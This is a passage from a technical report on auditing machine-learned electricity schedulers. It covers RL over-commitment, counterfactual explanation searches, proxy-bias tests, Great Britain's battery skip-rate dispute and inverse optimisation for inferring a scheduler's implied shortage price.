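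DQN fits the theory less well. Agents that began by imitating the merit-order rule kept 20.5 units on during training when 0.5% of decisions were random, 26.0 at 2%, and 27.3 at 10%. The total increase of about seven units is close to the predicted one, but most of it came between 0.5% and 2%, where the simulation predicts an increase of about two. Even with almost no randomness, the agents drifted about five units above the predicted 15. Without randomness, the number of units on swung between 14 and 48 from one saved version to the next.

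Pramita and O'Sullivan hypothesise that DQN favours spare units because it values each unit separately, averaging over the other units' possible actions. On this account, keeping a unit on is the safe choice when the others are unpredictable, even if the best joint plan would switch it off. They did not test agents that choose units one after another, taking earlier choices into account. Such a test could show how much of the problem comes from independent decisions.

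### Imitation followed by cautious fine-tuning

If exploration causes the over-commitment, an agent that starts from a good policy and explores little should avoid it. Pramita and O'Sullivan solved 300 training cases, trained PPO to imitate the solutions, and then fine-tuned it on the cost of its own plans. They cut the learning rate to a third, halved the limit on how far each update could move the policy, and removed the entropy bonus. The reward was the written objective relative to the solver's cost for the same case and hour. The dispatch calculation used a four-hour lookahead.

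The resulting policies cost 2.6% more than the optimum, or 5.2% more with penalties, compared with 10.1% more for the best merit-order rule. Fine-tuning removed most of the shortages left by imitation within 100,000 training steps, by keeping one or two more units on. In the test that started from 13.8 units, the cautious settings kept the number between 13.6 and 14.3. Removing only the entropy bonus let it rise to between 15.8 and 18.8. This suggests that smaller steps help as well as lower noise, though the study did not vary the step size alone.

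The final policies still hold more spare capacity than the optimum, with a median of 16% to 17% above net demand compared with 3%. They also leave 20 to 31 MWh unserved per case, because they switch some units at the wrong time. Only 71% of cases have less than 1 MWh unserved under these policies, compared with all cases under the optimum. An operator who has an exact solver would give up some reliability for speed by using the policy instead. The policy and its dispatch take about 0.12 seconds, while the solver takes a median of 52 seconds.

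### Using the policy to speed up an exact solver

The operator can also keep the solver and give it the fine-tuned policy's plan as a starting point. This hardly shortened the calculation, because the solver spends most of its time proving that no better plan exists. But it did improve the plans available at the 100-second time limit, from an average of 2.37% above the best known cost to 0.07%. Starting from a merit-order plan gave 0.10%, so this use hardly needs a learned policy.

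Fritz and colleagues made the solver much faster by fixing the decisions with the highest confidence in advance. Pramita and O'Sullivan fixed only decisions to leave a unit off.

| Source of the fixed decisions | Decisions fixed | Speed-up | Average extra cost | Worst extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy, probability below 0.1% | 59% | 3.8 times | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned policy, probability below 5% | 66% | 8.5 times | 0.25% | 5.5% |
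| Imitation-only policy, same number fixed as in the top row | 59% | 4.9 times | 0.15% | 8.9% |
| Merit-order rule with a 50% margin | 62% | 8.1 times | 3.46% | 30.3% |

Here the learned policy clearly beats the rule, and fine-tuning mainly improves the worst cases. The imitation-only policy can be confident in situations its teacher never visited, while the fine-tuned one has learned from the consequences of its own mistakes. An agent trained from scratch was no use, because it was confident about only 5% of decisions and fixing those made the solver slower.

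These speed-ups are lower bounds, because the unaided solver ran out of time in 42% of cases. They are not comparable with the 20.8-fold speed-up reported by Fritz and colleagues, who used the full system, a different solver, and thresholds tuned for each generator.

### A procedure for the comparisons

Pramita and O'Sullivan recommend that studies of learned schedulers report seven kinds of result. An auditor can produce them in this order:

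1. Solve the scheduler's own problem exactly, with the same equipment, limits, prices and forecasts, and record how close the solver came to proving its answer.
2. Run a simple rule, such as merit order with several margins, through the same dispatch and cost calculations as the scheduler.
3. Calculate the cost of each plan relative to a benchmark, with and without penalties for unserved and surplus energy, and show how it varies between cases. In O'Malley and colleagues' 10-generator tests, both learned agents had a lower median cost than the deterministic program, but their total cost was about 50% higher because a few days went very badly.
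4. Beside the cost, give the share of demand served and the share of feasible plans, and name the dispatch method. A method that spread output across all the units that were on, cheap or not, raised the cost of the optimum's own commitments by 3.6% and left 459 MWh unserved per case.
5. Count the average number of units on, the unserved and surplus energy, and how often the policy's random choices differ from its preferred ones.
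6. Score the scheduler and the rule on the training reward. If training involved random exploration, do this once without it and once with similar noise in both.
7. Repeat everything for at least three separate training runs, and preferably five or more, using validation cases to choose which saved version of each to test.

An auditor can carry out the comparison with a rule, the unit counts and the own-reward test on an existing scheduler's saved policies, without retraining it. The own-reward test also needs the original reward code. If the developer won't release that code, the auditor can't tell a bad reward from bad training.

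### When spare units are worth having

The benchmark uses perfect forecasts, so any unit beyond what the optimum needs has no value as reserve and counts as waste. On a real grid, some of those units would cover forecast errors and breakdowns.

The three-generator example shows how much this can distort a comparison. A solver that knows demand in advance readies C only for the 1% of hours with a peak, at an average total cost of $4,555 an hour. If unserved energy costs $10,000/MWh, a scheduler that doesn't know demand in advance should always ready C, at an average total cost of $6,535 an hour. It looks 43% too expensive, although no scheduler without foresight could do better. For a scheduler that works from uncertain forecasts, the auditor should use a stochastic optimum with the same forecasts as the main reference. The gap between the scheduler and the perfect-foresight optimum can then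 be used to measure the cost of uncertainty, as O'Malley and colleagues do.

Some designs may not over-commit. O'Malley and colleagues' agents faced uncertain forecasts, and on some days they committed too few units and cut off a large amount of demand. These agents chose units one after another instead of independently, which might reduce the need to commit extra units as insurance. But they also trained on the logarithm of cost, which makes large shortages count for less, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

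The model has no power lines, so a spare unit can replace any other, even though on a real network a unit behind a full line could not. Pramita and O'Sullivan also left out storage, partly because it might hide the effect they wanted to study. Batteries or hydro plants could cover a random switch-off for an hour or two, which would make spare units less valuable in training. The model also omits limits on how fast 12 of the 51 units can shut down. Adding these limits changes the optimal cost by less than 0.3% on average, but some individual plans would need adjusting before a real operator could use them.

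## Changing one input to see what drives the plan

A cost comparison shows how well a scheduler performs but not which inputs its decisions depend on. An auditor can find that out by changing an input and checking whether the plan responds as it should. To explain a particular decision to someone, the auditor can take the plan that person expected and search for the smallest input change that would produce it.

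### Predicting the response first

The auditor should write down the expected response before running the test, because it is easy to find a reason for almost any response afterwards. Some predictions follow from the mathematics. If a generator becomes dearer to run, the best plan can't use more of it in total. Let $f(z)$ be the original cost of plan $z$ and $p(z)$ the generator's total output over the planning period. Raise its running cost by $\delta$ per MWh. If $z$ is the best plan before the change and $z'$ the best plan after it, then

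$$f(z)\le f(z'),\qquad f(z')+\delta\,p(z')\le f(z)+\delta\,p(z).$$

Adding the two gives $p(z')\le p(z)$. This holds even with on/off decisions, although output may still rise in a single hour. If a solver stops within $\epsilon$ dollars of the best cost, output can rise by up to $2\epsilon/\delta$. With a tolerance of $10,000, a $1 increase in running cost is almost useless as a test, because the tolerance alone could account for a rise of up to 20,000 MWh. With a $50 increase, it could account for at most 400 MWh.

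In the three-generator example, with unserved energy priced at $10,000/MWh, readying C is worthwhile if it costs less than $2,970. If the auditor raises that cost from $2,000 to $3,500, the scheduler should leave C off. If it still readies C, it may be using a higher price for unserved energy, which the next section shows how to calculate from the cost at which the scheduler stops readying C. It may also be unable to respond to costs because they never changed in its training data, as in the EPRI competition.

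Other predictions are only rules of thumb. For example, higher demand should normally not reduce the capacity that is switched on, but in an optimal plan it sometimes does. Suppose a 100 MW gas turbine costs $500 to start and $100/MWh to run, and an 80 MW steam unit costs $3,000 to start and $30/MWh to run. Supplying 20 MW for one hour costs $2,500 with the turbine and $3,600 with the steam unit, so the optimal plan uses the turbine. At 70 MW, the turbine costs $7,500 and the steam unit $5,100, so the plan uses the steam unit instead and capacity falls from 100 to 80 MW. The auditor should therefore run an exact solver with the same input change and investigate the cases in which its response differs from the scheduler's.

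| Change | Expected response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one generator's running cost | Its total output does not rise | Differences within the solver's tolerance |
| Raise demand in every hour | Switched-on capacity does not fall | A smaller unit with lower running costs takes over |
| Raise the rating of a line | Total cost does not rise | Differences within the solver's tolerance |
| Multiply every cost and penalty by ten | The plan stays the same | Several plans cost the same |
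| Swap two electrically identical districts | Their cuts swap | Several plans cost the same |

### Swapping two districts

Suppose the North and the South have identical lines, the same shortage price and the same record of past cuts. Demand is 110 MW in the North and 80 MW in the South, and the scheduler has to cut 30 MW. It cuts demand by the same percentage in each, taking 17.4 MW from the North and 12.6 MW from the South.

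The auditor now swaps the two districts' demands but leaves their names and their places in the list of inputs unchanged. The cuts should become 12.6 MW in the North and 17.4 MW in the South. Suppose the scheduler instead cuts 9 MW from the North and 21 MW from the South. Over the two one-hour runs, each district has had the same two demands, so each should have lost 30 MWh. Instead, the South has lost 33.6 MWh and the North 26.4 MWh. Demand can't explain this 7.2 MWh difference, so the cause must be something that stayed with the district, such as its name or its place in the list.

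An ordinary neural network can easily learn such a difference, because it has separate weights for each input position. A model that imitates a solver may also have copied the solver's tie-breaking rule, if that rule always cuts the same district.

The swap has to move everything that should affect the cut, including hospitals and other priority customers. Few real districts match closely enough, so the auditor can build a matching pair in simulation by giving both districts the same lines. Alternatively, the auditor can swap the real districts' demands, run both the scheduler and an exact solver that uses the same fairness rule, and compare how their plans change. The change in the solver's plan shows how much of the asymmetry comes from the network itself.

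### Searching for the smallest change that gives the expected plan

The input-change tests above need a prediction. Often the auditor has only a complaint, such as a generator's owner asking why the scheduler passed over a cheap unit. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, answer such questions by finding the nearest inputs for which the expected plan would have been the best one. Let $x$ be the actual inputs, $x'$ the changed inputs, $Z$ the set of plans that match the expectation, and $X$ the set of inputs that the auditor allows. The search solves

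$$\min_{x',\,z}\ \|x'-x\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\in\arg\min_{y:\,g(y;x')\le 0} f(y;x'),\quad z\in Z,\quad x'\in X.$$

The distance $\|x'-x\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes, so minimizing it tends to change only a few inputs. The problem has two levels because the plan $z$ must be the cheapest plan for the changed inputs. Without that condition, the search could return any plan that meets the limits.

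For optimal power flow in its linear form, a set of equations and inequalities can replace the inner problem. Each limit $i$ has a shadow price $\lambda_i$, the saving from relaxing it by one unit. At the optimum every limit is either fully used or has a shadow price of zero. One on/off variable $b_i$ per limit expresses this choice:

$$0\le\lambda_i\le K_i b_i,\qquad 0\le -g_i\le K_i(1-b_i),\qquad b_i\in\{0,1\},$$

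where $K_i$ is a large constant. The result is a single mixed-integer problem that ordinary software can solve.

Unit commitment needs a different method, because those conditions no longer identify the best plan when the plan includes on/off decisions. Fritz and Bukhsh use an algorithm that alternates between two calculations. The first finds the smallest demand change that makes the expected plan cheaper than every alternative found so far. The second solves unit commitment for the changed demand. If this produces a cheaper plan that doesn't match the expectation, the algorithm adds that plan's on/off pattern to the list of alternatives and repeats both calculations.

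### Why the cheapest generator ran at half power

Fritz and Bukhsh work through a network with five nodes, or buses. Each generator can produce up to 500 MW and each line can carry 240 MW. Generator 5 is the cheapest, yet the best plan runs it at only 233.8 MW. They ask what change in demand alone would have raised its output to at least 400 MW. The smallest such change is an increase in demand at node 3 from 140 to 190 MW.

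The example gives the original plan and the demand change. Solving the flow equations with the network's standard line data reproduces the original plan and gives the rest of the new plan.

| Generator | Node | Running cost | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $14/MWh | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| 2 | 1 | $15/MWh | 306 MW | 105 MW |
| 3 | 3 | $30/MWh | 486 MW | 500 MW |
| 4 | 4 | $40/MWh | 14 MW | 85 MW |
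| 5 | 5 | $10/MWh | 234 MW | 400 MW |

When demand at node 3 rises by 50 MW, generator 3 can add only 14 MW before it reaches its maximum, so node 3 sends 36 MW less to node 4. The flow on the parallel line from node 1 to node 4 must also fall, from 240 to 205 MW. Generator 4, the most expensive, makes up the shortfall at node 4. Node 5, which used to receive 26 MW from node 1, now sends 140 MW to node 1, which lets generator 5 replace much of generator 2's output.

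The line from node 1 to node 4 is no longer full, but the line between nodes 4 and 5, which had the highest shadow price at $53.2, still is. An auditor who looked only at shadow prices would have blamed the wrong line, because a shadow price measures how much one more megawatt of line capacity would save, not what would make generator 5 run more.

The answer explains the plan but doesn't recommend a remedy. Serving the extra 50 MW raises the hourly cost by about $1,900, or $38 per megawatt-hour, even though the cheapest generator now runs much more. Small test changes can also mislead. The first 14 MW of extra demand at node 3 has no effect on generator 5, because generator 3 covers it, so an auditor who tried an increase of 10 MW would have concluded that demand there was irrelevant.

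### A morning ramp and the time the search takes

In Fritz and Bukhsh's unit commitment case, a cheap, slow unit supplies most of the demand and two others cover the peaks. For the morning peak, the best plan uses the unit that costs $50/MWh and leaves off the one that costs $20/MWh. Reducing demand by about 18 MW at 7:00 would have brought in the $20 unit and greatly changed the plan from 5:00 until 14:00. The $20 unit stayed off because demand rose steeply between 6:00 and 8:00. It and the slow unit can together add only 50 MW an hour, whereas the $50 unit alone can add 100 MW an hour.

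Fritz and Bukhsh then asked 200 questions about each of several test networks, with a limit of ten minutes per question. They also tried shortcuts based on past solutions. For optimal power flow, they searched 5,000 solved cases for limits that were always fully used or never fully used, and fixed the on/off variables for those limits in advance. For unit commitment, they fixed the generator decisions that were the same on all 500 recorded days. They also used the nearest recorded day that matched the expectation to cap the size of the change.

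| Problem | Exact method: questions answered | Exact method: average time | With shortcut: questions answered | With shortcut: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal power flow, 89 nodes | 200 | 5.9 s | 200 | 0.3 s |
| Optimal power flow, 118 nodes | 153 | 62.7 s | 200 | 6.0 s |
| Optimal power flow, 300 nodes | 0 | – | 200 | 6.6 s |
| Unit commitment, 118 nodes | 190 | 39.6 s | 193 | 29.6 s |
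| Unit commitment, 300 nodes | 162 | 112.0 s | 183 | 24.8 s |

The averages leave out at least some of the searches that ran out of time. On the largest network, unit commitment looks easier than optimal power flow only because the unit commitment model ignores the lines, and the search can change just 24 hourly totals instead of the demand at every node. Fritz and Bukhsh expect that a model with demand at each node could quickly become too slow for their algorithm.

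The shortcuts sometimes miss the nearest answer. In unit commitment, they made the demand change about 13% larger on average, but nearly 31 times larger in the worst case. On a 30-node network, the optimal power flow shortcut returned changes averaging 21% of peak demand when the exact method needed less than 6%. Most of that error also occurred without the shortcut, and Fritz and Bukhsh suspect that some of the constants $K_i$ were too small. If the expected plan needs a combination of limits that never occurred in the records, the search may find no answer. This is a serious weakness in an audit because people tend to ask about unusual decisions.

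Looking up the nearest past case that matches the expectation is a poor substitute for finding the smallest change that would meet it on large networks. For optimal power flow on the 118-node network, the smallest change averaged only 2.4% of the distance to the nearest matching case.

### When a neural network replaces the solver

If a trained network $\pi$ produces the plan, the inner optimisation disappears and the search becomes

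$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(x')\in Z,\quad x'\in X.$$

This is often easier to compute, since the auditor can follow the network's gradient as in the worst-case search described earlier. However, the answer describes the network's behaviour and may have nothing to do with the grid. A tiny zigzag in the hourly demand forecast might make the network switch a generator on, even though no real day has such a pattern and it would not change an exact solver's plan. The auditor should therefore also run the changed inputs through an exact solver. If only the network changes to the expected plan, the cause is a fault in the network or a pattern it learned from something other than cost and limits.

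Several changes can also be equally small. Suppose a network readies C whenever total demand passes 160 MW, and demand is now 150 MW. An extra 10 MW in the North, in the South or split between them is an equally good explanation. An auditor who reports only the change in one district makes that district look responsible.

Mohammadian, Van Boven and Baker (2025), in *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization*, ask for several answers at once. Their models don't schedule anything. They judge whether a pattern of demand has any workable dispatch, and the search looks for load changes that would turn a "no" into a "yes". For $k$ answers $c_1,\dots,c_k$ it minimises

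$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell(c_i)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|c_i-x\|_1-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|c_i-c_j\|_1}.$$

The loss $\ell$ penalises answers that the model still classifies as unworkable, the middle term keeps the answers close to the original demand, and the determinant is larger when the answers differ from one another.

A conventional solver confirmed that the suggested changes made every unworkable test case workable on networks with 30 and 300 nodes, even though the neural network classified only 86.3% of test cases correctly on the larger one. One likely reason is that the search changes demand by more than necessary, since a direct optimisation restored a workable dispatch with smaller changes on average. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the suggested changes are the smallest that would work.

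The auditor can exclude unrealistic answers through the set $X$, which can fix the calendar and the equipment ratings, keep each input within its recorded range, and limit how fast demand changes from hour to hour. Inputs that depend on one another have to change together. If the search lowers the temperature, for example, it should also recalculate the demand forecast.

The distance itself can account for inputs that usually rise and fall together. A common choice is

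$$D^2=(x'-x)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x'-x),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs in past data. Suppose demand in the North and in the South each has a standard deviation of 10 MW, with a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 10 MW gives $D^2\approx1.05$. Raising the North alone by 20 MW gives $D^2\approx21$, although the sum of the absolute changes is 20 MW either way. The search would now prefer the shared increase, which is much more like a real day.

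### Testing for a proxy of a protected group

A scheduler with no information about ethnicity, income or disability can still treat such groups differently if it uses an input that correlates with them. A postcode is the obvious example. Average consumption, rooftop solar and past outages can carry similar information, so deleting the postcode may not solve the problem. The auditor needs census figures for each district, even though the scheduler never uses them, and can then proceed as follows:

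1. Train a simple model to predict a district's group composition from the scheduler's inputs. If it predicts well, those inputs contain a possible proxy. This doesn't yet show that the scheduler uses it.
2. Replace each district's postcode with one from an electrically similar district whose residents differ, and leave everything else unchanged. Any change in the cuts comes from the postcode.
3. Repeat this for the other suspect inputs, separately and then together, because a network may rely on one when another gives no useful information.
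4. Run the same cases through an exact solver that has only the electrical data and the published priorities, and measure the gap between groups in its plans.

Suppose districts with a high share of minority residents lose 18% of their demand in simulated shortages and other districts lose 12%. If swapping their postcodes in the input shrinks the gap from 6 percentage points to 2, about 4 points depend on the postcode. If the exact solver's plans also have a 2-point gap, the grid's layout or the priority rules can explain what remains. Those rules, like the circuit exemptions in Texas, may need a separate review.

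A postcode can also have a legitimate effect, for instance if it indicates which districts have old and unreliable cables. The designer can check this by giving the model the condition of the cables, retraining it without the postcode, and repeating the test. If the gap remains, the cables or another input may be responsible. If it disappears and the plans cost no more, the postcode was not needed.

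### Skipped batteries in Great Britain

Great Britain has argued for several years about why its electricity control room passes over cheap units. In the Balancing Mechanism, generators, batteries and flexible customers offer to raise or lower their output at stated prices, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) chooses among them close to real time. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as accepting a more expensive action when a cheaper one was available. *UK's Electricity System Operator 'underusing' battery storage to solve network constraints* (Green, 2024) reported that a group of battery developers complained to the government and the operator in September 2024 that skips were discouraging investment and raising bills.

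The operator already published reasons for its out-of-order decisions, but LCP Delta (2024), the consultancy it hired to review the problem, found that many of the decisions remained unexplained. NESO now lists the units that were in merit, meaning cheap enough to use, in each five-minute period. It also gives the reason for excluding any of them from the skip count, such as a full line or a unit that needs too much notice. The skip rate is the share of the energy remaining after these exclusions that was skipped.

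Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, writes in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December. The average for January to June 2026 was 31%, just above the 30% target, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). The rate then rose to 39% in July, only 2.4 percentage points lower than in July 2025, so some of the improvement by December may have been seasonal.

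The skip rate for batteries was about 44% in both Julys. Battery energy in merit rose from 138 to 374 GWh, and the amount skipped rose from 61 to 166 GWh. NESO suggests that engineers may have committed slower units early and held batteries back for flexibility, then had less use for the batteries when conditions changed. NESO could test this by replaying those days without the early commitments.

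Modo Energy, which analyses battery markets, reports a far worse figure. It says NESO used only 5% of in-merit battery offers in August 2026, down from 12% a year earlier. NESO's skip rate for battery offers in July was 45%. The two measures differ too much to share a denominator, so anyone quoting a skip rate should say which energy it counts.

Some skips save money. A battery behind a full line may sell its energy, accept NESO's instruction not to deliver it, and then sell the same energy again. Ofgem's *Repetitive Re Trading Policy Paper* (2026) attributes this to market arrangements that send storage operators ineffective signals. Suppose a 10 MW battery holds 20 MWh and the line stays full for ten hours. Holding the battery back costs £30/MWh, and turning down a wind farm costs £60/MWh. Holding the battery back for all ten hours costs £3,000, while turning down the wind farm for two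 hours so the battery can empty costs £1,200. A method that judges each five-minute period separately records the second choice as a skip because holding the battery back costs less per MWh, so an auditor has to rerun the whole time the line is full.

NESO is consulting from 29 October to 26 November 2026 on how to treat such batteries. The options include turning down generators before storage and limiting how many times a battery can charge and discharge while the line is full. In March 2026, NESO and the industry agreed a method for counting skips behind full lines. NESO planned in *Dispatch efficiency beyond energy* to publish the results by the end of June, but according to the August report they were still due later in the year.

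The published reasons show why NESO passed over the battery, but not what would have changed the decision, which the battery's owner may want to know. Fritz and Bukhsh cite the dispute as a use for their method. The answer would depend on which inputs the search is allowed to change. If a price £5 lower would have been enough, the owner can act on that, but if only a higher line rating would have helped, no realistic price would have made a difference.

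Outsiders can't yet run such a search on the real system because NESO doesn't publish details of the network constraints. It says that market rules and the sensitivity of the data prevent it from doing so. The data it does publish have also contained errors, and its *Skip rate in merit post system action August 2026* (2026) records that NESO reissued every dataset twice in 2025 to fix them.

The quality of internal records came under scrutiny after a heatwave in June 2026, when control room staff alleged that managers had concealed the risk of power cuts. Ofgem's *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat* orders an analysis of what the control room decided and why, and of whether its records are sufficient to establish this. EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026) reported in October that a separate inquiry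 by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland had found no evidence that NESO told staff to suppress records. UA.News' *Inquiry finds cultural and control problems at Britain’s Neso*, citing the Guardian, adds that the inquiry found significant problems of culture and oversight, and that Ofgem has until 31 March 2027 to publish its own findings.

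## Working out the weights a scheduler acts on

Changing a scheduler's inputs shows which facts affect its plans. An operator also needs to know how many dollars the scheduler will spend to avoid a megawatt-hour of unserved energy, and how much cost it will accept to share a cut more evenly. Training can distort the documented prices, so the auditor has to work out the actual weights from the plans.

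### Tracing the trade-off curve

In the three-generator example, leaving C off adds no cost but leaves an expected 0.3 MWh unserved. Readying C adds $2,030 and leaves nothing unserved. Now suppose a factory offers, for a flat fee of $900, to stand ready to cut its own use by 10 MW if the peak comes.

| Plan | Added cost | Expected unserved energy |
|---|---|---|
| C off | $0 | 0.3 MWh |
| Factory contract | $900 | 0.2 MWh |
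| C ready | $2,030 | 0 |
| C ready and factory contract | $2,920 | 0 |

The top three plans form the trade-off curve, since switching between them improves one aim only by worsening the other. Paying for both precautions is off the curve because it costs $890 more than C alone and serves no more demand.

The most common way to trace such a curve is a weighted sum. The solver minimises

$$f_{\text{cost}}(z)+\lambda f_{\text{uns}}(z)$$

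for one price $\lambda$ after another, and the auditor records each plan $z$ that it returns. In this example the method misses the contract. The contract beats leaving C off only if $\lambda$ is above $9,000/MWh, and it beats readying C only if $\lambda$ is below $5,650/MWh. No price meets both conditions, so the solver jumps from one end of the curve to the other at $6,767/MWh. On a graph of cost against unserved energy, a weighted sum finds only the points that a straight line can touch from below, and the contract sits in a dent. On/off decisions create dents like this, whereas the curve for a purely linear dispatch has none.

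Limiting one aim while optimising the other finds the missing plan:

$$\min_z\ f_{\text{cost}}(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_{\text{uns}}(z)\le e.$$

When $e$ is 0.25 MWh, the solver selects the contract. The auditor can trace the whole curve by lowering $e$ in small steps. If two plans cost the same, the solver may return the one with more unserved energy, so the auditor should hold the cost constant and solve again to minimize unserved energy.

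Including fairness adds a second limit, such as one on the largest share of demand that any area loses. Testing ten levels of each limit takes 100 calculations per test case, so the auditor may have to trace the curve on a sample of days.

Weighted sums can also skip plans where the curve is straight. The 30 MW cut is an example, with lost demand priced at $10,000/MWh in the North and $9,900/MWh in the South. The cheapest plan cuts 37.5% of the South's demand. Each percentage point taken off the South's loss adds $80 to the cost, until both areas lose 15.8%. With a penalty below $80 per percentage point of the largest loss, the scheduler therefore cuts 37.5% of the South's demand, and with a higher penalty it cuts 15.8%. Reliably getting a plan in between requires a limit on the largest loss.

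### Placing the learned scheduler on the curve

The auditor runs the scheduler on the test cases and records its average operating cost excluding penalties, its unserved energy and its largest loss in any area. The exact solver then searches for the cheapest plans that do at least as well on unserved energy and largest loss. The scheduler's waste is its average operating cost minus the average cost of those plans.

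The solver must use the same forecasts as the scheduler. Because the solver stops within a tolerance of the optimum, the waste is at least the scheduler's cost minus the cost of the solver's plan, and at most the scheduler's cost minus the solver's lower bound.

The agents that Pramita and O'Sullivan trained from scratch were far off the curve. The exact optimum served slightly more demand with about half as many units on, so no shortage price would justify the agents' extra units on that benchmark.

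When the gap is close to zero, the scheduler's position on the curve shows how it trades one aim against another, but this trade-off can't always be expressed as a price. For example, a scheduler that buys the factory contract every day is on the curve, but no shortage price explains its choice, although a daily limit on unserved energy would.

The period over which the operator counts unserved energy matters here too. Readying C on one day in three leaves the same average of 0.2 MWh unserved as buying the contract every day, but it costs only $677 a day on average. If the operator cares about the yearly total, buying the contract every day wastes $223 a day. The same reasoning can show that a scheduler's weights are inconsistent. Suppose a scheduler spends $1,500 on Monday to avoid an expected 0.1 MWh of unserved energy and on Tuesday declines to spend $300 to avoid the same amount. Either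 choice could be on that day's curve, but reversing the two would save $1,200 and leave the total expected unserved energy unchanged.

Different rules can produce the same plan. For example, a scheduler that cuts the South by 25% and takes the rest of the reduction from the North could be following a ceiling, a charge on the largest loss, or a penalty that rises with the depth of each cut. To tell these apart, the auditor can raise the price gap between the areas from $100 to $200.

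| Rule that gives the South a 25% cut | South's cut after the gap doubles |
|---|---|
| No area may lose more than 25% | 25% |
| A charge of exactly $80 per percentage point of the largest loss | 37.5% |
| A penalty that rises with depth, at $629/MWh for a complete cut | 34.2% |

### Reading a price from the point where a decision flips

Drawing a whole curve takes many calculations. A cheaper method is to vary one input until a single decision changes. Let $p$ be the chance of the 190 MW peak that the scheduler receives as an input. Readying C breaks even when

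$$30\,p\,(\lambda-100)=2{,}000,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=100+\frac{2{,}000}{30\,p}.$$

If unserved energy is priced at $10,000/MWh, the scheduler should ready C once $p$ passes 0.67%. If the auditor raises $p$ gradually and the scheduler readies C only at 5%, it is acting as if unserved energy cost about $1,433/MWh, a seventh of the stated price. The precision of this estimate depends on the size of the steps in $p$. If the auditor tested 4% and then 5%, the implied price could be anywhere between $1,433 and $1,767/MWh.

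The equation multiplies a probability by a price, so the scheduler may instead be applying the full $10,000/MWh but treating a 5% chance as if it were 0.67%. A model trained on data with few peaks could easily do this. Raising the price in the reward would correct an underweighted price, but to correct an underweighted probability the designer needs more peaks in the training data or a better treatment of the probability input.

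Making the shortage certain separates the two. The auditor sets demand slightly above the 160 MW that A and B can supply, gives it a probability of 100%, and increases the shortfall $s$ until C comes on. The break-even is now

$$s\,(\lambda-100)=2{,}000.$$

C should come on at about 0.2 MW if the price is intact and at 1.5 MW if the price is $1,433/MWh. A result in between suggests that the scheduler is distorting both the price and the 5%. For example, if C comes on at 0.5 MW, the implied price is $4,100/MWh, and the scheduler must also be treating 5% as about 1.7%.

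This test doesn't rule out that the scheduler has the right price and probability but acts as if readying C cost $14,850 instead of $2,000. C would then also come on at 1.5 MW. To check, the auditor can remove the shortage and make C worth readying for its fuel savings alone. At a demand of 150 MW, C can replace 40 MW of B's output. If B's running cost rises from $50/MWh to $150/MWh, the saving covers the $2,000.

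A scheduler might also follow a rule without weighing costs, such as covering any demand level with at least a 5% chance of occurring. That rule implies a price of $1,100/MWh for a 40 MW shortfall and $40,100/MWh for a 1 MW shortfall.

| Why C comes on only at a 5% chance | Certain shortfall that brings C on | Running cost of B that brings C on, with no shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Unserved energy valued at $1,433/MWh | 1.5 MW | $150/MWh |
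| 5% treated as 0.67% | 0.2 MW | $150/MWh |
| Readying C treated as costing $14,850 | 1.5 MW | $471/MWh |
| Rule to cover any demand with a 5% chance | Any size | None |

A capped penalty can look like a distorted probability. The $100,000 cap on the hourly penalty described earlier doesn't affect the price of small shortfalls, so C still comes on when a shortfall of 0.2 MW is certain. For the 30 MW shortfall, the cap delays C until the chance reaches 2.06%. An auditor with only these two results might conclude that the scheduler treats probabilities as about a third of their true size. The auditor can distinguish the two explanations by fixing the chance at 5% and varying the shortfall. C should come on at about 4 MW if the penalty is capped and at about 12 MW if the probability is distorted.

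The scheduler needs an input that includes probabilities, such as a set of 100 demand scenarios in which the auditor can edit five. If it receives only a single forecast, its estimate of the risk is fixed in its trained parameters, and the auditor can't vary the risk separately from the price. A shortfall that is certain to happen may also be unlike anything in the training data. A scheduler that learned from forecasts with errors of several megawatts would be right to ready C before the forecast reaches 160 MW, which would make its price look too high. Repeating the test at intermediate probabilities helps detect this. At a 50% chance, for example, a scheduler with an intact price brings C on at a shortfall of 0.4 MW.

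Economists face the same difficulty when they study people, whose choices reflect both what they want and what they expect. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers methods for inferring both from behaviour. It cites a 2022 proof that observing choices in several environments can be enough to predict behaviour in a new one, even if the reward remains partly unknown. The environments must differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. Auditors therefore have a reason to vary probabilities, sizes and costs instead of collecting more decisions under the same conditions.

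### Inverse optimisation

Flipping one decision at a time works for one or two weights. Inverse optimisation handles many weights and decisions together. It rests on a simple condition, which Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, a survey of the field, trace to the earliest work: an observed plan is optimal if it scores at least as well as every feasible alternative. Let $\phi(z)$ list a plan's fuel cost, start-up cost, unserved energy and other features, and let $\theta$ list their weights. For an observed plan $\hat z$, the weights must satisfy

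$$\theta^{\top}\phi(\hat z)\le\theta^{\top}\phi(z)\qquad\text{for every feasible plan } z.$$

Each alternative plan rules out some weights, and the rest form a cone. If $\theta$ is in the cone, so is ten times $\theta$. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that this holds for mixed-integer problems such as unit commitment as well as for linear ones.

Unit commitment has far too many feasible plans to list, so the usual algorithm generates only the ones it needs:

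1. Choose weights that satisfy all the inequalities found so far.
2. Solve unit commitment with those weights.
3. If the solver finds a plan that scores better than the observed one, add its inequality and return to the first step. Otherwise stop.

Chan and colleagues' survey cites evidence that alternatives close to the observed plan are often enough, which makes each round faster.

The following record shows how the inequalities narrow down a price. The scheduler receives the correct probabilities, and the auditor assumes that it uses them and C's costs correctly.

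| Shortfall without C | Chance | Decision | Implied shortage price |
|---|---|---|---|
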